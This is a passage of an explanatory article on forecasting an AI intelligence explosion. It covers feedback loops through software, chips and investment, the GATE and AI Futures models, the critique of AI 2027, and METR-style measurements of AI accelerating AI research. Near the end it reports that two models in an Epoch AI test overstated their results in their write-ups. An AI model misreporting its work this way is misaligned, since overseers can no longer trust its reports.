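| 3 | 3.3 | 10 | 7.5 | 125% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 10 | 9.7 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 10.0 | 3% |

By the end of the second month, growth has tripled, and an observer might reasonably conclude that an explosion has begun. AI keeps improving its part of the system faster and faster, but by the fourth month that part uses so few resources that further gains hardly matter. Growth would pick up again if AI learned to improve the other part.

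A spurt can also end because an algorithm gets close to its limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, the program can become at most twice as fast. Data may impose a similar limit. Filtering out poor text before training seems to give a one-time boost, although Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help produce new material for later stages of training.

They expect the biggest gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new types of model. An experiment by METR suggests how such gains can run out. In it, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated cost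 of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

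## Feedback through chips, factories and investment

AI could relieve a shortage of computing power by designing better chips, building more of them or earning the money to buy them. Each creates a feedback loop that models with a fixed stock of chips leave out. So progress might accelerate even if better software alone can't sustain an acceleration. But these loops depend on factories, power plants and investors, so each cycle takes longer than a cycle of software improvement.

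### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques developers apply after training. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

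| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | months to refit factories, then many months to produce the chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 times |

Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip researchers work at other companies, often learn from a more experienced colleague, and need physical experiments to test their ideas. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been slow compared with other areas of AI.

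The estimates of room to grow are rough. The software estimate uses the same kind of comparison with human learning as Davidson and Houlden's median ceiling, which was ten times lower. Chip technology could improve about a hundredfold with current types of chip, and a millionfold in all before reaching Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. The energy available on Earth limits chip production, and capturing all the sun's energy would add another factor of a billion.

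The chances in the table apply once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. Forethought bases its estimate for chip technology on how quickly past research lowered the cost of computing power. For chip production, if robots can build robots and everything else a factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots puts the loop above the threshold. Scarce raw materials could bring it back below, though innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

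Forethought gives a 75% chance that the software and chip-technology loops together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would. If the first two loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one would accelerate by itself. The 75% estimate is lower, which implies that the two loops tend to succeed or fail together. All these probabilities are judgements.

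Unlike a better algorithm, a better chip design doesn't improve the chips already in use. If chip designers double the speed of new chips, a laboratory with 1,000 old chips has to buy 500 new ones to double its effective compute.

An explosion could therefore take several forms. Forethought's "gradual" scenario needs all three loops and starts at about the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the hardware loops later cause another acceleration. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before progress has noticeably slowed.

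### The investment loop

More capable AI can also earn revenue or attract investors, and the developer spends the money on chips and data that make the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can work for one company long before AI affects the economy as a whole, because a growing company can buy more chips without changing their price much. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022.

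The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.5%, a 1% rise in revenue increases purchases of computing power and data by 1%, and 1% more of both raises capability by 0.4%. The strength is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. It would have to exceed 1 for the loop to produce an acceleration without better algorithms.

### When several stocks grow at once

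Multiplying elasticities is enough for a single loop, but when several stocks grow and each adds to the growth of the others, a forecaster has to consider all the links together. The next table gives invented elasticities for two stocks, algorithmic efficiency and chips.

| | Effect of 1% more algorithmic efficiency | Effect of 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which efficiency improves | +0.8% | +0.3% |
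| Speed at which the chip stock grows | +0.5% | +0.6% |

If the number of chips is fixed, 1% more efficiency speeds up efficiency improvements by only 0.8%. A constant growth rate would require a 1% speedup, so efficiency growth slows down. If efficiency is fixed, growth of the chip stock also slows down, because 1% more chips speeds up additions to the stock by only 0.6%. But if both rise by 1%, efficiency improvements speed up by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%, and additions to the chip stock speed up by 0.5% + 0.6% = 1.1%. Both speedups exceed 1%, so both growth rates rise.

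The four numbers form a feedback matrix, which converts changes in the stocks into changes in the speeds at which they grow. The conversion usually alters the proportions between the changes. For example, a rise in efficiency alone changes the two speeds by different amounts. Some combinations of changes keep their proportions and are only scaled by a factor, called an eigenvalue. Here a 1% rise in both stocks raises both speeds by 1.1%, so 1.1 is an eigenvalue. The other eigenvalue is 0.3. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates by itself when the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

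With two stocks, a shortcut is to check whether the product of the links between them is larger than the product of the amounts by which their loops fall short of 1. Here the links are 0.3 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.15, and the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.08, so progress accelerates. If both links were 0.2, their product would be only 0.04, and progress would still slow down with the two loops combined.

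The next table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year. In the last column, efficiency and the chip stock double together.

| Doubling | Efficiency, chips fixed | Chips, efficiency fixed | Both growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th | 21 months | 3 years | 9 months |
| 10th | 3.5 years | 12 years | 6 months |
| 20th | 14 years | 194 years | 3 months |

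When both stocks grow, they become infinite after about fifteen years. Someone who measured only one could miss the acceleration. Suppose efficiency is growing by 1% a week and the chip stock by 0.5%. The weekly gain in efficiency then rises by 0.8% + 0.15% = 0.95% a week, slightly less than the 1% needed to keep efficiency's growth rate constant, so that rate falls. But the chip stock's growth rate is rising, which will eventually make efficiency accelerate too.

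Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. They show that, if neither algorithmic progress nor the investment loop can accelerate on its own, progress accelerates when the strengths of three effects add up to more than 1. These effects are the software loop, investment in training and data, and investment in computing power for research. If their strengths were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.24, the total would be 1.04 and progress would accelerate, even though the strongest effect is well below 1.

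This condition requires five more elasticities than the software loop alone. It also assumes that when output or revenue rises by 1%, companies invest 1% more in each kind of computing power and in data. Investors' expectations could easily make the real response larger or smaller.

### How little automation an explosion might need

Cunningham and colleagues took the eigenvalue condition from a more general model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The model represents the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens the links between sectors, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

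*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of this work, calculates that AI would need to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating tasks in hardware research contributes much more to growth than automating tasks in producing ordinary goods, because research has historically improved hardware so quickly. In another calculation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years.

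The 13% threshold depends on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so tasks that only people can do never cap output. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and warn that an economy just over the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output. The 13% figure is therefore more useful for showing how strongly the loops reinforce one another than as a warning level for governments.

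Automating physical production could matter more for economic growth than automating research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of AI that can do essentially all work. They found that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it on its own.

### What GATE assumes and projects

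*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, simulates the investment loop for the whole world economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the output goes back into investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how automation will proceed and so invests heavily before AI produces much.

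Building quickly costs extra. If x is the computing power added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, a simplified version of GATE's formula multiplies the usual price by

((1 + x)^χ − 1)/(χ·x)

where χ sets how steeply costs rise. GATE uses values above 2. With χ = 3, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the usual price per unit, doubling the stock costs 2.3 times, and quadrupling it costs 7 times. The existing stock also loses about 30% of its computing power each year through wear and obsolescence. Heat sets a final limit, which GATE bases on chips of the current type using 1% of the solar energy that Earth receives.

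Epoch AI released the *GATE* model in March 2025. Its results suggested that investment in computing power could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. World growth in the model rose to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% a year. In June, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated 30% of tasks. For growth to exceed 30% a year, AI had to automate 50% to 70% of tasks.

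They then added three obstacles: companies received only part of the benefit of their research, investors thought there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and people who lost work to AI could not move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it exceeded 30% around full automation.

GATE's short-term projections are much less believable. The default version put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually do their work. By comparison, the announced investment in OpenAI's Stargate project was $500 billion. The model also projected 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Adding the first two obstacles to the model lowered initial investment only to about 15%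 of world output.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may see problems the model misses. The projection is better read as an estimate of what investment would be worth if everyone knew full automation was coming. Since investment drives growth in the model, an error in projected investment carries over to projected growth.

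GATE omits technological progress outside AI, which would raise growth. It also lets AI replace people without robots, which makes automation too easy, and it can't represent a software intelligence explosion that leaves the rest of the economy largely unchanged. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts, including Epoch AI's, whose estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

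### Construction time, money and weakening links

Chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to the figures in GATE. If each generation of factories had to wait for the last, only about three generations would fit into the six years of Davidson and colleagues' calculation. An explosion that fast would have to come mostly from software and better use of existing factories. Building new power plants could cause further delays, and GATE does not model electricity supply.

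Forethought expects AI to shorten these delays. It points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. This suggests that physics allows computing machinery to reproduce very fast, but Forethought notes that a fly's brain can't run many different programs as a chip can. The example is little help in predicting how soon anyone could build factories that copy themselves.

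Money may run out sooner. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware spending grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that pace, investment in computing power would rise from its March 2025 level to a tenth of world output in mid-2029 and to all of it about two and a half years later. Growth in investment must therefore slow within a few years unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

So far there is little sign of that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors provide most of the money they spend. Investment can therefore grow faster than AI's economic value for a time, and the loop could stop abruptly if investors changed their minds.

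The links can also weaken as the stocks grow, because adding chips doesn't add people to do the tasks that AI can't. Suppose AI labour and human labour have equal weight in the substitution function, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. When the two are equal, 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.5%. After AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises output by only 0.09%, and after it has grown a hundredfold, by 0.01%.

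If a loop containing this link starts with a strength of 1.5, its strength falls to 1 by the time AI labour has doubled. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, the same fall takes about a thirtyfold increase in AI labour. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the weakening. A forecast based on today's elasticities therefore also needs an estimate of how quickly AI will become able to do new tasks in factories and on building sites, as well as in research.

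## Simulations with many components

A model that includes researchers, chips, automation and investment needs a value for each, and most of those values are uncertain. Forecasters usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a range of plausible values for each parameter, and a computer then draws one value from each range, runs the model and records when AI reaches some milestone, repeating the process thousands of times. If a fifth of the runs reach the milestone by 2028, the forecast gives a 20% chance of reaching it by then. The median forecast is the date by which half of the runs have reached it.

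In August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project used a small model to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model subtracts 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up of an automated coder at 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

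The other rows of the table combine figures that the group discussed but Kokotajlo did not adopt as central estimates.

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Time until an automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 32 | 17 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 32 | 48 months |

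If these were the only five runs, the median would be 21 months and the chance of an automated coder within a year would be 20%. Such a distribution covers uncertainty about the parameters, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. It also depends on how the forecaster chose the ranges.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson simulated a takeoff in terms of effective compute. He used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute developers would need to train AI that can do every cognitive task people do. He then estimated how much less they would need for AI that can do 20% of those tasks. The ratio between the two is the effective-compute gap, and the length of takeoff is the time needed to cross that gap.

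Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, effective compute grows faster, which shortens the time needed to cross the gap. Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute initially grows tenfold a year. Without help from AI, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI's help makes each tenfold increase take 20% less time than the one before, crossing the gap takes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 years.

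Davidson gave about even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in under three years. With his preferred settings, the model predicted AI able to do every task by 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, putting newer data into his model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, which uses the same method, gives 2034 with its median settings.

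Forecasters have since moved away from using the brain as a starting point, because they can now extrapolate from what AI systems do. Neither Davidson's model nor *GATE* was meant to describe the period after full automation in much detail. Davidson's later work with Houlden covers that period.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had found hardly any plausible scenarios that followed events all the way through. They published simulations alongside the story to show that its dates were possible. None of them considered 2027 the median year for superintelligence.

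The simulations predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and run in many copies. One method started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave about 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland required the curve to reach tasks that take a person ten years, while Jurkovic required only tasks of six weeks.

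In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of these simulations, and one of its main criticisms was of the accelerating curve. The curve's doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach Lifland's ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year, without allowing for AI's help with research.

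| Reduction in each doubling time | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | 234 months | never |
| 5% | 51 months | 84 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months | 30 months |

With the published 10% reduction, starting from an ability 60 billion times lower delays the result by only eight months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed reduction and hardly at all on the current state of AI. Every run on the accelerating curve used exactly 10%, so the published range of dates left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

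The authors expected acceleration partly because they thought going from one-week to one-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, because a beginner with good tutorials might manage a week-long programming job, while a year-long one usually takes years of experience. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

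The critique also ran the simulation backwards. The formula for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. For the forecasters' preferred method, the write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland replied that the fitted curve had informed those choices.

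The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first wrote that the criticisms did not significantly move their overall median, then added that the resulting changes might. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems identified by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one median from August 2027 to November 2029. The authors still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that combining the two is better.

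titotal's objection to the curve was sound, and a correction of 27 months is large for a forecast that originally looked only two or three years ahead. However, a faulty model doesn't show that its date is wrong. titotal proposed no replacement and advised people to make plans that would work under very different rates of progress.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these simulations with a single three-stage model that covers both the approach to full automation and the period after it.

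1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a length that the forecaster thinks an automated coder would need. It adjusts the trend for changes in the growth of chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that successive doublings get easier.
2. **Automating research taste.** AI that writes all the code can set up experiments quickly, but someone still has to choose good ones and learn from the results. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", whose judgement matches that of the best human researcher. A company with such an AI would no longer need human researchers.
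3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. One milestone on the way is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later, when AI's lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

Faster coding helps less as computing power for experiments runs short, so the third stage depends mainly on research taste. If better taste leads to new AI systems with even better taste, AI's contribution to research might keep doubling, each time faster than the last, even with no extra chips. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity". Whether it happens in the model depends on three estimates: how much more top researchers learn from an experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly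 ideas get harder to find.

With the median settings there is no taste-only singularity, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each takes at most about 70% as long as the last, which was the typical pace in *AI 2027*. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years at the median setting and under ten months at the *AI 2027* setting. Actual runs of the model differ less because they also include growth in computing power and some further help from coding.

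The forecasters treated these outputs as a starting point. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, but he moved his forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. The model gave a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, which he raised to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from 2029 to 2030, and wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

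With median parameters, the new model reached the superhuman coder milestone in December 2031, about five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. The group estimated how much each change contributed to this difference.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Revised parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
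| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came directly from newer time-horizon measurements. The largest part came from a programming error and an economic error. The old model implied that permanently doubling research speed would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. In Jones's equation, a one-time increase in effort raises the growth rate only temporarily, because it also makes ideas harder to find sooner.

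### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR keeps some of these ideas in two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log E))

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing power, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and v sets how steeply it rises.

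The division by 1−f reflects the assumption that people work only on tasks AI cannot do. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same staff can spend ten times as long on each remaining task. But Kwa gives labour a small exponent, α. With α = 0.2, a tenfold increase in effective labour speeds up software research by only about 60%.

The steepness v has one of the largest effects on the forecast. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. In January 2026 he estimated that efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. The table shows how long it would take to go from 50% to 99% of the tasks at that pace.

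| 1/v | Extra effective compute to go from 50% to 73% of tasks | Extra to go from 50% to 99% | Years from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 1,000 times | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20 times | 1 million times | 5.4 |
| 4.2 | 67 times | 240 million times | 7.5 |

In the full model, automation shortens these times and slower growth in computing power after 2029 lengthens them. The summary gives a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation, although a later passage gives mid-2032. Besides v, the most important parameter is β. Kwa found that the median falls after 2036 only if automation is slow and ideas quickly get harder to find. He concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

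That conclusion is less independent of the AI Futures Model than it looks, because Kwa based his own model on it. He took many of his ranges from other forecasts and conversations, and spent about 15 hours on the work. He also thinks it is infeasible to test his model on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

The larger model is much more sensitive to one assumption, how quickly successive time-horizon doublings get easier. Kwa found that changing this rate could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers time horizons too poorly defined to settle the rate, so he left them out. When Kokotajlo assumed a purely exponential trend and kept his other settings unchanged, his date moved five years later, to 2034.

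The extra parameters are mainly useful for answering questions that the simple model can't address. A separate measure of research taste lets forecasters simulate the step from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence, and a later version that simulates the leading company's training runs can estimate the effect of limiting that company's computing power. The extra parameters also help forecasters find where they disagree, but they don't clearly make the predicted date of automation more accurate. Adding a parameter without good data replaces a guess about the result with a guess about an input.

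### How the forecasts changed in 2026

Press reports in early 2026 described the new model as pushing back the AI Futures Project's predictions. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these articles contained substantial errors. Part of the difficulty is that the scenario's date, the model's median and each author's own forecast differed from the beginning. The group then revised its forecasts three times during the year.

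| Date | Forecast | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder around the end of 2029 (Kokotajlo) or in mid-2032 (Lifland) | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift for Lifland | New data and revised parameters |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | New ways to estimate when coding will be automated |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all authors) | New estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |

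The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, AI 2027. The scenario's takeoff lasts through 2027, ending 33 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the pace, those 33 months become 51, so the takeoff would end in mid-2029. The estimate depends on how the predictions are combined, since the median individual prediction was at 84% of the expected pace. By July, newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75%.

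In August the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons, because nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It instead gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, and some to AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. However, the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, which would also explain the agreement. The August version also included the time needed to train each new system, which made its predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

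The November revision was much larger, and most of it came from new evidence. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, using METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold pace). According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the group's reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario reaches 1.7 only around April 2027, about five months later.

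This comparison covers only how much AI speeds up its own development, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that reality was behind the scenario. The gap may be wide on other measures. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons at 80% reliability are 111 times as long as those OpenAI reported for real internal work.

The August model had not predicted a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of runs had reached it by November. To update the forecast, the authors kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

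| Method | Median date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity gains | mid-2028 |

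Keeping only the runs that match new data is reasonable if the model has the right structure. Otherwise, the surviving runs may match for the wrong reasons, and their forecasts are of little use. The authors offered several explanations for the model's failure but could not decide between them. When they also required runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the surviving runs implied slower growth and a later date.

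The figure of 1.7 is uncertain too. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total implies that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.24 to 2.6. A forecast based on the lower figure would have been much less dramatic.

Kwa's simpler model would probably have done no better. With α = 0.2, AI would have to multiply effective research labour by 1.7^5, or about 14, to speed up software research by a factor of 1.7. That requires AI to do about 93% of the tasks. If AI could do 40% in January 2026, 1/v is 3, and growth continues at that month's rates, the model would reach 93% in about mid-2029. Both models may have underestimated AI's effect on research, or METR's estimate may be too high.

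Other forecasters accepted part of the update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which are hard to collect, and METR's findings are not relevant to that argument. He also thinks that growth in computing power for experiments may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration.

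His objection identifies a weakness that the simulations can hide. The AI Futures Model tracks in detail how well AI can do AI research, but its developers say it translates this into general ability only very roughly. Running the model thousands of times with different values for that link doesn't provide evidence that the link exists.

### Whether detail makes forecasts better

The dispute over detail concerns both whether it makes a simulation more accurate and whether it makes the results look better supported than they are. Both issues came up in an online exchange about Davidson and Houlden's simulations of a software intelligence explosion. A critic argued that their paper had far more statistics and formal structure than its sparse evidence justified, especially on how far software could improve before reaching a ceiling. The critic wrote that most readers would not spend hours checking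 the inputs and would assume that a forecast of "exactly how big" an explosion might be contained real evidence of its size.

Davidson agreed to remove the word "exactly" and to state more prominently that the estimate of the ceiling involved guesswork. He pointed out that the paper already described the analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and that reviewers had found the warnings in an earlier draft excessive. But he disagreed that a less detailed analysis would have made better predictions, and asked which piece of evidence he should have left out. In his view, writing down the equations lets other people change the inputs and see how the results change, and running many simulations shows what the stated uncertainties imply.

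Another commenter compared the exercise to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its side is known only to within 10%. Davidson accepted the general point but replied that it did not apply to his model, because he was not calculating inputs or results to high precision. The commenter was more concerned that the result depended almost entirely on the ceiling, which could determine whether AI progress led to slightly better software engineering or to a superintelligence. Davidson thought there was some evidence about the ceiling. For example, ten years of progress would require about a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, more than many technologies have achieved in their history, so returns might well fall too low before then to keep progress accelerating.

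Davidson has the stronger argument about accuracy. Someone who guesses a date without a model also makes assumptions about the ceiling and the returns to research, but nobody can examine them. With *AI 2027*, by contrast, titotal could find errors in the old simulations because the authors had published their code, and the authors could then calculate how much those errors mattered.

The critic is also right to worry about appearance. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the weeks before titotal's critique appeared, and few could have noticed that the model fixed its most important parameter at 10%. Warnings help only a little when a chart shows a smooth distribution of dates. Forecasters could reduce the problem by showing how the median moves when they change the few assumptions that matter most, as Kwa did, and by separating the inputs they measured from those they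 guessed.

A model can also make assumptions explicit without producing a date. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project mapped the main hypotheses in debates about advanced AI, including takeoff, and linked each to the claims that depend on it. Two people can use such a map to find where they disagree before choosing any numbers. If they then assign probabilities to the hypotheses and claims to calculate an overall risk, they face the same shortage of evidence as people who build simulations.

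## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Every simulation of takeoff needs an estimate of how much improvements in AI speed up further AI research. Nobody can observe this speedup directly, so researchers use substitutes. Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect, but they cover only part of research. The amount of code produced and estimates of researchers' productivity come closer to measuring the speedup. The closest measure is the pace of a laboratory's overall progress, although it is hard to tell how much of a change in that pace is due to AI.

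### Performance on set tasks

To measure time horizons, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the time people need, and the model may finish much sooner. Suppose a model's horizon is 27 hours and its odds of success halve whenever tasks get twice as long. The model then completes 80% of tasks that take people just under 7 hours, 67% of those that take 13.5 hours and 33% of those that take 54 hours.

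The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is up from about an hour in March 2025. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. But the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse on METR's tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). None of the AI evaluations that models designed seemed useful to METR's staff, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

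Two tests from October 2026 examined harder parts of research and gave opposite impressions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill made little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model in December 2025 was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

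Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two models that had not seen the human method ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

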